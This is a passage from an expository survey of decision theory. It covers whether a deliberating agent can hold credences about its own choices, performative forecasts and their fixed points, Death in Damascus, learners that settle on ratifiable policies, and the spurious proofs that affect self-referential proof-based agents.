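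Rabinowicz replies that an agent can hold a belief that is irrelevant to her choice. Someone deciding what to have for lunch does not lose her beliefs about the population of Peru. He also thinks that act credences are useful. The woman who has ordered fish on twenty visits can save time by skipping the meat dishes, since she is unlikely to order one. Changes in act credence might also explain why people sometimes waver between two options. Spohn told Rabinowicz that these are matters for a theory of how people deliberate, which decision theory is not. That is a fair defence of leaving act credences out of decision theory, but the strong thesis is about what a deliberating agent can believe, and real deliberators do have to decide which options to consider.

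### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, agrees with Spohn and Levi that reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always a fallacy. Yet he thinks nobody can explain a deliberate act without the agent's credences about her own acts. As Liu and Price describe his model, an agent's confidence that she will decide on A rises and falls with how good A looks to her. If A and its alternative seem equally good, she is equally confident of each decision. When she becomes certain of one, she has made up her mind.

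The agent becomes more confident that she will choose an option because she likes it, which looks like wishful thinking. Joyce, following David Velleman, answers that such beliefs are self-fulfilling. If believing that she will decide on A leads her to decide on A, her growing confidence is evidence that she will. She would be equally justified in becoming confident of the opposite decision. Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may ignore any other evidence she has about what she is likely to do, a claim he calls the evidential autonomy thesis.

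Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment is enough to explain this freedom. They imagine a coin with a sentence on each face stating that the coin has landed with that face up. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but someone who knows that the coin is biased has evidence about how it will land and cannot just ignore it. If an agent may ignore evidence about her own choice, something other than self-fulfilment must distinguish choosing from tossing a coin.

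### Credences that come and go

Hájek (2016) argues against the strong thesis case by case. Suppose you think in the afternoon that you are 50% likely to choose red wine with dinner. On the strong thesis, you lose this credence when you begin to deliberate at seven, and you gain a new one once you have chosen. You learn nothing at seven that justifies the loss. The gap also violates the Reflection principle, which requires your credence now to equal the credence you expect to have later.

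In another case, someone studies an unidentified agent's situation, forms credences about what that agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. It would be odd if all those credences then disappeared. It also seems odd that onlookers can have credences about her choice if she cannot, since she usually knows more about herself than they do.

Liu and Price answer that gaps like these are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it until she discovers new evidence at lunch. She spends the afternoon working out what it means. Saying she is still 75% confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. The village constable, who missed the evidence, can have a definite credence all afternoon because he knows less than she does. Marple also expects to spend the afternoon without a settled opinion, so a strict reading of Reflection would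 require her to give up her credence before lunch.

The example shows that a gap can be harmless, but not that deliberation must cause one. Unlike the person choosing the wine, Marple has new evidence to think about. Her gap would also shrink if she thought faster. Liu and Price acknowledge both points and look for a deeper reason in the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge.

### The agreement between Ramsey and Joyce

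Someone who wonders whether she believes that it is raining normally looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind for signs of the belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about herself to a question about the world. Moran argues that transparency also applies to action, since a person who wonders what she is about to do normally considers what would be worth doing.

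Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks him whether he will have toast today, which calls for an order, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, which calls for a forecast. But if she asks both questions about today while he is still deciding, he will answer both by deciding whether to have toast.

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. As an agent deliberates, she moves gradually towards doing A. Ramsey would call her state an intention, because its function is to make something true, and would reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence. Joyce calls the same state a belief, but one that provides its own evidence. Levi denies that a deliberating agent predicts her choice from ordinary evidence, and Joyce accepts something very close to this under the name of evidential autonomy.

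Liu and Price still go further than Joyce, who says that the agent need not follow the evidence about what she will do. They claim that she cannot consult it at all while she is deliberating. They allow that her phone might hold a forecast of her breakfast order based on her past orders, but they do not count this as her own credence, because the phone shares no responsibility for the order. The same reasoning would exclude Rabinowicz's forecasting module, even though it is in her head. If someone counts the phone or the module as part of the agent, Liu and Price accept that the strong thesis is false of that larger agent.

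### Hard resolutions

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes the middle position that deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out. Her main example, borrowed from Berislav Marušić, is someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will probably give up the training, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run, but if she believes she will keep it up, she goes against her evidence.

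In a variant, the runner always keeps her exercise resolutions, but she can enter the race only by winning a lottery with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner should not treat them alike, because she controls whether she keeps training but not whether she wins the lottery. If she treats her training as a lottery, she might cause her own failure. She should still pay attention to her record. A longtime smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try without support and fail as a result.

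Vavova sketches two ways this could work formally. The runner's credence that she will give up might be lower than the statistics suggest, or the statistics might count as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Neither is convincing yet. The runner's earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she broke 70% of them, so this one being up to her is no obvious reason to expect better. Training also takes months, so most of the choices in question lie in the future, and Levi already lets her predict those. Vavova's puzzle about sincere resolutions is real, but it gives little support to a thesis about the choice someone is making now.

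### Being sure and still having to decide

Fink held that someone who already knew the result of her deliberation would already have made her decision. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, rejects this, citing what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose a woman is thinking about adopting a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident too. But she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to, and she has not decided. As she gradually comes to see them, she trusts the prediction more and never has to set it aside.

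The woman's certainty about what she will choose comes from her friend's testimony, and she has not yet decided. If she had predicted her choice by weighing the reasons herself, a critic could say that she had already decided and that her certainty came from the decision.

In a more fanciful case, a man who keeps skipping his morning walk pays neuroscientists to make sure he decides to go every day at 7:30. One cold morning, shortly before 7:30, he decides to stay on the couch. He remains confident that the scientists will change his mind, and at 7:30 he thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk". His prediction was right, but it did not get him off the couch, and he still had to decide to walk in order to walk intentionally.

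The main objection is that people can make a choice about the future only if they regard it as open. Hieronymi replies that this confuses being uncertain of an outcome with believing that it depends on one's decision. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness. The outcome is uncertain, but deciding whether to have the illness would be pointless because nothing she does can affect it. In the adoption case, the woman is certain of the outcome but believes that it depends on her decision. Someone making a choice needs to believe that it makes a difference, but she does not need to be unsure what she will choose.

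If Hieronymi is right, Levi's weak thesis is false, and so is Liu and Price's claim that deliberation shuts out evidence about the choice. The cases are also awkward for Joyce, because the woman is certain of her decision before she has made it, although he could say that certainty based on testimony is not the kind that completes a deliberation. Levi has a better reply, which is that his weak thesis excludes only absolute certainty, and people who trust a friend's judgement rarely have that. If the woman did regard not adopting as impossible, Levi could say that she had only one option left, which he accepts is a coherent way for someone to see her situation. But she would still have to decide to adopt, and it would be strange not to call this a choice.

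### Predicting instead of deciding

Someone who is sure what they will choose still has to make the choice. White imagines a friend who comes into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that it would be better to save it, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. The prediction may be accurate, but White thinks the friend is wrong to treat his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is a matter for him to decide.

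Marušić concludes from examples like this that whenever an act is up to someone and she settles whether she will do it by looking at the evidence, she evades a decision she ought to make. White thinks this goes too far. Suppose it would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel on the phone. You may reasonably send an email instead. In doing so, you recognise that a resolution you make now may not last through the call, without denying that you would be responsible for the cruel remark. Spohn's and Levi's arguments do not apply here either, because you are predicting what you would say later, while your present choice is whether to call.

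People can still use such predictions as excuses. White's example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend tells him something embarrassing, and he reasons that he will betray her sooner or later, so he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. If his prediction is right, a simple comparison of expected values may favor telling the secret now, just as it favors sending the email. White therefore adds a constraint against opportunism: people may not use their expected failings to gain benefits they would have to give up if they were more virtuous or strong-willed. This rules out Pierre's plan, which would let him profit from his disloyalty, but allows the email, which limits the damage from a bad temper.

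White also describes a Pierre who reveals the secret now because he predicts that he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do far more harm. White finds this acceptable, and Hieronymi agrees. In her view, the self-serving Pierre goes wrong because he acts now on reasons that he thinks would be bad ones for betraying his friend later. Both Pierres make the same prediction, so the fault cannot lie in the prediction.

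### Which versions survive

The strong thesis is true if a credence is by definition a betting rate, because no ordinary bet can isolate a belief about an act that the bettor controls. If the thesis is meant to cover everything an agent may believe while deciding, it remains unproven, and the happy cases count against it. A much safer claim is that the probability of an act is not in itself a reason to do it or to avoid it. Levi, Joyce and White agree on this, and it holds whether or not the agent has act credences.

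The weak thesis is correct if it is read as a claim about control, because an agent cannot sensibly choose between two options if it believes that its decision will make no difference to which one happens. If it is read as a ban on certainty, it is too strong for agents who are content to do what they expect to do. But Bob, who rebels against every forecast of his own behaviour that he sees, would stop being certain of a choice as soon as he noticed his certainty.

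## Predictions that stay true after the agent learns them

Bob can falsify any forecast he sees because his behaviour changes abruptly at 50%. If he responded more gradually, the researchers might find a fixed point, which is a prediction that remains correct after the agent has learned it and responded to it. Social scientists worked out when fixed points exist by studying forecasts that a whole population hears.

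### Published forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with authority would change what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani replied formally in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which studied prices, and Herbert Simon published a formal reply the same year, using elections. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the result. If R(x) is the outcome that follows when a newspaper publishes the forecast x, a fixed point is a forecast for which R(x) = x.

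Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay home when she looks sure to win, so that her percentage of the vote is 84 minus half the published forecast. If the forecast is 60%, she gets 54%, and if it is 54%, she gets 57%. A forecast of 56% stays true after it is published, because she then gets 56%.

A fixed point exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. If the newspaper publishes 0%, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it publishes 100%, the outcome cannot be higher. Without a jump, the two must therefore be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. Real votes come in whole numbers, but if the outcome jumps by only one vote in a million, there is still a forecast accurate to within about that amount.

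A newspaper that can print only "she will win" or "she will lose" may have no correct headline to print. If the first would keep so many supporters at home that she loses, and the second would bring out so many that she wins, both are false. Bob can choose from a range of percentages, but he has the same problem. His probability of acting jumps from 100% to 0% at a forecast of 50%, so it never equals the forecast.

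Continuity also helps less in a more realistic economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast may not reach it. In the example above, the published figures go from 60 to 54, 57 and 55.5, and converge on 56. Suppose the candidate's percentage were instead 140 minus 1.5 times the forecast, at least for forecasts in this range. The fixed point would still be 56, but the figures would go from 60 to 50, 65 and 42.5, getting further from 56 each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same problem in machine learning, where developers retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced. Under suitable conditions, repeated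 retraining converges if that influence is weak enough.

Forecasters don't need continuity if they randomise and accept a weaker standard of correctness. Suppose the researchers toss a coin to decide whether to show Bob 50% or 49.9%. He will act about half the time, which matches their average forecast, although each forecast is wrong by about 50 points. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that algorithms can efficiently find randomised forecasts that are correct on average in this sense, even in much more complicated settings and however abruptly people respond.

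Perdomo also shows that a forecast can meet this standard and still be bad. In a hypothetical school, pupils told they have a 50% chance of passing pass half the time, while pupils told 100% gain confidence and all pass. Both forecasts are fixed points, but the 50% forecast gives no information about which pupils will pass, and half of them fail.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not solve this. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest probability gets the best expected score, provided the forecast has no effect on the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when the forecast does have an effect, the best-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point. Suppose the probability of an event is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast, so the only fixed point is 0.5. One common rule sets the penalty at the squared difference between the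 forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 1 is inaccurate, because it makes the event only 80% likely, but its average penalty is lower, at 0.2.

### Death in Damascus

An agent that forms a credence about its own choice is in the position of both the newspaper and the voters. Whether or not deliberating agents should have such credences, they can make a causal decision theorist's calculations cycle between options. The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper on causal decision theory, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) analyses it at length. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains his surprise: their appointment had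 always been in Aleppo.

Suppose the man knows that Death follows an appointment book written weeks ago from reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book lists the city he is in. Suppose also that Death's prediction is right 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses, that survival is worth 10 to him, and that traveling to Aleppo reduces his payoff by 1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
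|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let q be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be there is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. The choice has no influence on the book, so the causal formula uses this same figure to evaluate both cities:

CDT(Damascus) = 10(0.1 + 0.8q) = 1 + 8q

CDT(Aleppo) = 10(0.9 − 0.8q) − 1 = 8 − 8q

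If the man is sure he will stay, q is 0, so Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 1. If he is sure he will go, q is 1, so Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 0. The two are equal only when q is 7/16, about 44%, where each is worth 4.5. Evidential decision theory avoids the circle because it does not use q. On this theory, either city gives him a 10% chance of survival, worth 1, but the journey makes Aleppo worse, so he should stay.

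Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if it still looks best assuming one has made it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable on the causal view, since an agent that is sure it will take both boxes still expects to gain $1,000 by doing so. Neither choice of city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. Tossing a suitably weighted coin might be, if Death can predict only that he will toss it and not how it will land. Armendt warns against solving a decision problem by adding an option, and a version of the story could easily forbid or penalise coin tosses.

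### Revising a credence until it settles

The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested modelling deliberation as a process in which evaluating the options changes the agent's credences about what it will do, which in turn changes the evaluations. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, states a simple version, in which an agent's credence in an option rises at a rate proportional to its advantage over the alternative. In Damascus, the advantage of going to Aleppo is (8 − 8q) − (1 + 8q), or 7 − 16q. The man can therefore keep adding some fraction of 7 − 16q to q. Starting from a credence of 10%, three different fractions give these results:

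| Fraction | Start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The first two sequences approach 7/16, one steadily and the other by alternating above and below it. The third oscillates forever because the man adjusts his credence too much after each result. If he revised it continuously instead of in steps, it would always settle at 7/16, where neither city looks better and he has no reason to revise further.

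Defenders of causal decision theory disagree about whether he has to reach this point before he can choose rationally. Joyce argues that an agent must use all freely available relevant information, and each round of deliberation provides more until the credence settles. Frank Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent would have the settled credence from the start, and treats deliberation only as a way to show that such a credence exists. Armendt thinks an agent doesn't need the settled credence and should choose whatever is best according to its credences when it acts. Since thinking takes time, stopping early can be sensible.

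Armendt uses this view to answer an objection by Andy Egan. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. Most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also makes them miss. At first Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she has no lesion and would hit, and the causal formula favours shooting. Egan finds this irrational because someone who shoots should expect to miss. Armendt replies that Egan is combining the formula's first verdict with Mary's later beliefs. Once she expects to shoot, she also expects to miss, and the formula favours not shooting. That new verdict would in turn make it less likely that she has the lesion, so Egan has no obvious reason to stop the deliberation there.

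Evidential decision theorists can also use the process. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells hoped it would lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor's forecast is linked to the agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, then once the agent knows them, the choice provides no further evidence about the box. Skyrms showed that the process can stop before this happens. One-boxing is better on the evidential formula as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 in the other box. As the agent becomes almost certain that it will take one box, this increase in probability shrinks towards zero. When it falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes better and the agent's credence that it will one-box drops again, so the agent remains just short of certainty. Huttegger changes one of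 Skyrms's assumptions to remove this obstacle, but he does not claim that evidential and causal decision theory then agree in every case.

### Why a settled credence is not yet a choice

When the man in Damascus reaches a credence of 7/16, he still has to choose a city. Armendt accepts that the man can only break the tie, and suggests that anyone who recognises this kind of problem can skip revising their credences and just pick a city. The man will then expect Death to be in whichever city he picks, and wish he had picked the other. Arntzenius counts such foreseeable regret against a choice, while Joyce and Armendt do not.

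The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Skyrms sometimes treats indecision as just having certain credences about what one will do. On this view, no further process turns the indecision into an act. A man whose credence that he will go to Aleppo is 7/16 does not thereby plan to go seven times out of sixteen, and the model does not explain how he comes to make the trip. Even when indecision is a real mental state that somehow gets resolved, it may not be a good one to be in. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz considers a variant in which a man who is undecided can be certain of meeting Death. Going, staying and tossing a coin then all look better to him than remaining undecided, so it is not rational for him to remain undecided.

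The settled credence also gives the man an odd estimate of his chance of surviving. At 7/16, he thinks he would have a 45% chance if he stayed and a 55% chance if he went. Yet he knows that 90% of people in his position die, whichever city they choose. *Death in Damascus*, an entry on the website LessWrong, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection with Joyce. Suppose the journey is free and Death never errs, so the man's credence settles at one half. He can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. By the causal formula the ticket is worth $5.50, so he buys it, although he can be sure he will never collect. A causal decision theorist can still defend one half as the right figure for comparing the two cities, since neither choice would move Death, but it is a poor figure for deciding whether to buy the ticket.

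### A bonus for choosing irrationally

In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Haim Gaifman (1999) would stop the man's reasoning from becoming circular. He begins with a puzzle in which Adam may take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total. Mr Z., whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a further $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so it seems to earn the bonus. But if it earns $110, it is the rational choice and earns no bonus. Taking two boxes in the hope of a bonus fails for the same reason. Tossing a coin does not help either, because if that were rational, it would earn no bonus, and Adam would do better to take the $20.

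Gaifman compares the promise with the sentence "this sentence is false", which cannot be true or false without contradiction. In his solution, Adam must ignore the promise while he deliberates and take both boxes. The promise still has meaning for everyone else. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing it to be the worse choice, Mr Z. would owe him $100, but Adam cannot use this as a reason for taking one box.

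If Mr Z. instead offers the $100 bonus for choosing rationally, there is a fixed point in which Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. Gaifman thinks this promise is equally useless as a reason for choosing. If opening the second box cost $11, paying that to get another $10 would be irrational, and a promised bonus for rationality could not change that.

Gaifman derives his acyclicity principle from these cases. An agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act, but not to the agent's own choosing of it. He makes an exception for acts meant to show someone else what one has chosen, such as meeting a friend at the airport as a sign of affection. The principle implies that agents should not use predictions of their present choices as evidence, but it allows an agent to use a friend as a calculator. If she knows his preferences and works out faster than he can which option they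 favour, he may take her word for it, because he has already decided to take whichever option comes out best.

Gaifman applies the principle to a prophet whose advice includes a prediction. Eve is deciding whether to lend Clive money, and she estimates the expected value of lending at 8.9. Cassandra, who has a good record, expects Clive not to repay and puts the value at −3.3. Eve gives Cassandra's view a weight of 0.8, which makes the combined value −0.86, so she should refuse. But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record gets worse, the weight Eve gives her view falls to 0.7, and the value of lending rises to 0.36. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record improves and the value of lending is negative again. Gaifman argues that Eve can use her choice to judge Cassandra afterwards, but not while she is relying on Cassandra to make it, so she should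 refuse.

This is a sensible way to treat Cassandra, since Eve's choice does not make Cassandra any better at judging Clive. The man in Damascus is harder to advise, because to break the circle in the same way he would have to treat his choice as no evidence about Death's appointment, although he knows the book is nearly always right. Gaifman sees this difficulty in Newcomb's problem and asks whether someone who has repeatedly watched the predictor succeed can really say that her choice has no bearing on what is in the box.

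### Learners that never see a forecast

An agent can end up looking for a fixed point without holding any belief about its own choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent estimates the reward from each action, updates the estimates with experience, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. Its policy is the probability with which it takes each action. In these environments, rewards depend on the policy as well as the action. For example, if other drivers learn that self-driving cars are always cautious, they may cut in front of them more often.

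Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent of this kind has accurate estimates in the long run and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent still takes has the highest expected reward given the policy. This is because if an action outside the policy were better, an agent that kept trying every action would eventually discover this and start taking it more often.

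In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and taking both boxes always adds 5. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10 each time, and one that always two-boxes gets 5. Yet only two-boxing is ratifiable, because the second box adds 5 under any fixed policy. So if an agent keeps trying both actions and its policy settles, it settles on the worse one. An agent that stops exploring could get stuck on one-boxing, but only because it no longer tries two-boxing and so can't learn its reward.

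If the rewards change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, like the proof about published forecasts. But the agent may never reach a ratifiable policy. In a version of Death in Damascus without travel costs, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the action that currently looks best, apart from occasional random trials, so it cannot hold an even mixture and never settles. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often. Even a learner that can mix the actions evenly moves away from this policy whenever it comes close.

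### Knowledge from the future

Death's book contains predictions made in the past. Some philosophers think causal decision theory faces a separate problem if an agent has foreknowledge, which is knowledge of the future that the future events themselves cause. David Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic" than Newcomb's problem. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, imagines an oracle that perceives the future much as people remember the past, and argues that cases of foreknowledge raise no new problem for the theory.

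Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin. The black coin wins you $90 on heads and loses you $90 on tails. The white coin has no money at stake. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. If you expect to flip the white coin, you learn nothing about how the black one would have landed, so flipping black would still be worth $30 on average. If you expect to flip black, you expect to lose $90. If b is your credence that you will flip black, the expected value of flipping it is 30 − 120b dollars, which is positive when b is below 1/4 and negative when b is above it. As in Damascus, whichever option you expect to take looks worse than the other.

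In other cases, expecting to choose an option makes that option look best. Gallow imagines a fairy godmother who has left a cake in whichever city she predicted you would visit. If you expect to go to Aleppo, you expect the cake to be there, so Aleppo looks best, and the same is true of Damascus. Both choices are therefore ratifiable. An oracle can produce the same pattern. A pauper going into battle has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. The oracle tells him he will survive. If he expects to buy the armour, he should think it will probably save his life. If he expects not to buy it, he should think he will survive without it and can keep his money.

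Gallow thinks the theory is at fault for giving advice that depends on what you expect to do. He holds that a rational choice should not become irrational just because you are about to make it. But the theory has this fault even with ordinary predictors, so foreknowledge does not introduce it. He also rejects the fatalist reply that the pauper may as well save his money because he will survive anyway. The pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he will survive whatever he does.

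This defence does not cover every version of causal decision theory. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and the oracle says the coin will land tails. A formula that uses the coin's 50% chance gives the bet an expected value of $25 and recommends taking it, even though the agent is certain to lose $50. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed everything the choice does not influence, including how the coin lands. Lewis's version, which relies on chances at the time of choice, does not hold the coin's outcome fixed.

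In Gallow's simplest case, you can take $1 or $100, and the oracle says you will take the $1. He thinks you should still take the $100. If the oracle is right, you will choose badly, and knowing this in advance doesn't excuse it. As you begin to reach for the $100, you should start to doubt the prophecy or your memory of it. The philosopher Reuben Stern instead proposes a rule on which you hold your foreknowledge fixed while evaluating each option. But if the oracle says you will take the $100, using this rule to evaluate the $1 means considering what would happen if you took only the $1 and also took only the $100. Gallow sees no clear way to give that impossible situation a value.

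## How proofs about oneself spoil a choice, and rules that prevent it

Gallow saw no clear way to evaluate taking $1 while holding fixed that one takes $100. A deterministic program that can read its own code faces the same difficulty even without an oracle. Its code allows only one output, so the supposition that it returns anything else is false, and a false supposition implies anything. Slepnev found in 2010 that a program can still compare its options by proof, but small changes to the method produce agents whose proofs lead them to choose the worse of two options.

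### Comparing options that cannot happen

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and collects theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then returns the a that goes with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems are easy to prove from the text of world(), whatever the code of agent() may be:

- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000
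- agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000

If the agent finds only these, it returns 1 and gets the million.

The second theorem has a false premise, because the agent does not return 2. So "agent() = 2 implies world() = 0" is also true, and so is the same sentence with any other number. The agent is safe because it cannot prove these other sentences. Suppose it did prove a second utility for returning 2. Since world() cannot return two different numbers, a few more lines would prove that agent() is not 2. The agent could then prove that returning 2 yields a trillion, so it would return 2. It would have proved something false about itself, which is impossible in a sound system. This argument assumes that the extra lines fit within the length limit. The theorem the agent acts on always has a true premise, because acting on it makes the premise true.

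The agent cannot use this argument itself to conclude that it will return 1 and so prove that it does not return 2. As readers of Slepnev's post worked out, the argument assumes that the agent's formal system can be trusted, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove even its own consistency.

A simpler agent could replace each call to agent() in world() with a number and run the result. This would work just as well here, but it would miss a copy of the agent under another name. Slepnev's agent can detect such a copy by proving that the copy always returns the same number as agent().

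### Löb's theorem

One might expect PA to prove, for every sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA proves this only for sentences that it proves anyway. Writing □P for "PA proves P", his theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and suppose we add "not P" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove P. But PA fails to prove P exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so "not P" contradicts PA, and therefore PA proves P.

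An agent cannot adopt a general axiom that whatever it proves is true, because Löb's theorem would then let it prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for this reason once they contain self-referential sentences, and presents two logics designed to avoid this problem.

For most sentences, such as 2 + 2 = 5, PA cannot prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. PA can prove this for some sentences about an agent that acts on proofs, because the agent would make the sentence true if it found a proof of it, much like the self-fulfilling beliefs that Joyce describes. Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves the sentence itself.

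### Taking $5 instead of $10

Demski and Garrabrant use the simplest possible choice, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program returns whatever the agent returns:

```
def world():
    return agent()
```

The agent has limited time to search for a proof that taking $5 leads to some utility x and taking $10 leads to some smaller utility y. It returns 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise. One would expect it to find none. But let P be the sentence "if agent() = 5 then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then world() = 0".

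1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent, given enough time, finds a proof that $5 is better, and returns 5.
3. Since world() returns the same number, the first half of P is true.
4. Since agent() is not 10, the second half of P has a false premise, so it is true as well.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, because it uses only the code of the two programs.
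6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof. It contains no error, and "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, but only because the agent does not take the $10. More thought would not help, since the agent has already proved the statement. The agent will also never see evidence against it, because it never takes the $10.

People seem to manage this choice without trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She may come up with something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but that counts against the option she was right to reject, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant think the case shows that nobody can yet say what it means to work out the consequences of an act, even when the agent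 knows everything about the world. They are not worried that intelligent machines will actually turn down the $10.

### Valid proofs are not enough

According to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs could mislead agents of this kind. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the later name for Dai's 2009 proposal.) In Slepnev's example, an agent accepts proofs from another program. If it receives a valid proof that some act is best, it does that act. The other program looks for a proof that $5 is the most the agent can get, and hands it over. By the same reasoning as before, a valid proof of this exists because the agent would act on it, so checking every line for errors does not protect the agent.

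Using probabilities instead of proofs does not solve this either. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. A malicious program gives the agent a very high probability that returning 1 yields a payoff of 1. The agent therefore returns 2, which makes "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" vacuously true. Penalizing the program for assigning high probabilities to false sentences would not catch this.

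Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof comparing the two acts, trying short proofs first, and take whichever act the proof shows to be better. It would take the $10, since a proof that compares the actual payoffs is very short. But suppose world() performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. A proof of the actual payoffs must then work through the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it by showing that it never runs. The spurious proof can therefore be shorter, in which case the agent takes the $5. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice.

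### The diagonal step

Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that makes an agent do anything it proves it will not do. He formulated it in 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and it became known as the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proves that the rule works.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops only if it finds one, so the oracle can also report whether a statement is provable. Slepnev's agent uses it to ask what some formal system S can prove:

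1. If S proves that agent() ≠ a for some act a, return a at once.
2. For each act a, find a utility u such that S proves "agent() = a implies world() = u". If there is none for some act, give up.
3. Return the act with the highest utility found in step 2.

The first step is the diagonal step, which contradicts the agent's proofs about its own choice just as the two-line program contradicted predict(). Two lemmas show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

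The first lemma is that S proves both theorems listed earlier, that returning 1 yields a million and that returning 2 yields a thousand. Both theorems follow from the code of world() alone.

The second lemma is that S proves no other utility for either act. Suppose S proved that returning 1 yields 42. S also proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000, and these utilities contradict each other, so S would prove that agent() ≠ 1. The diagonal step would then make the agent return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument applies to returning 2. So in step 2 the agent finds exactly the two utilities from the first lemma, and in step 3 it returns 1.

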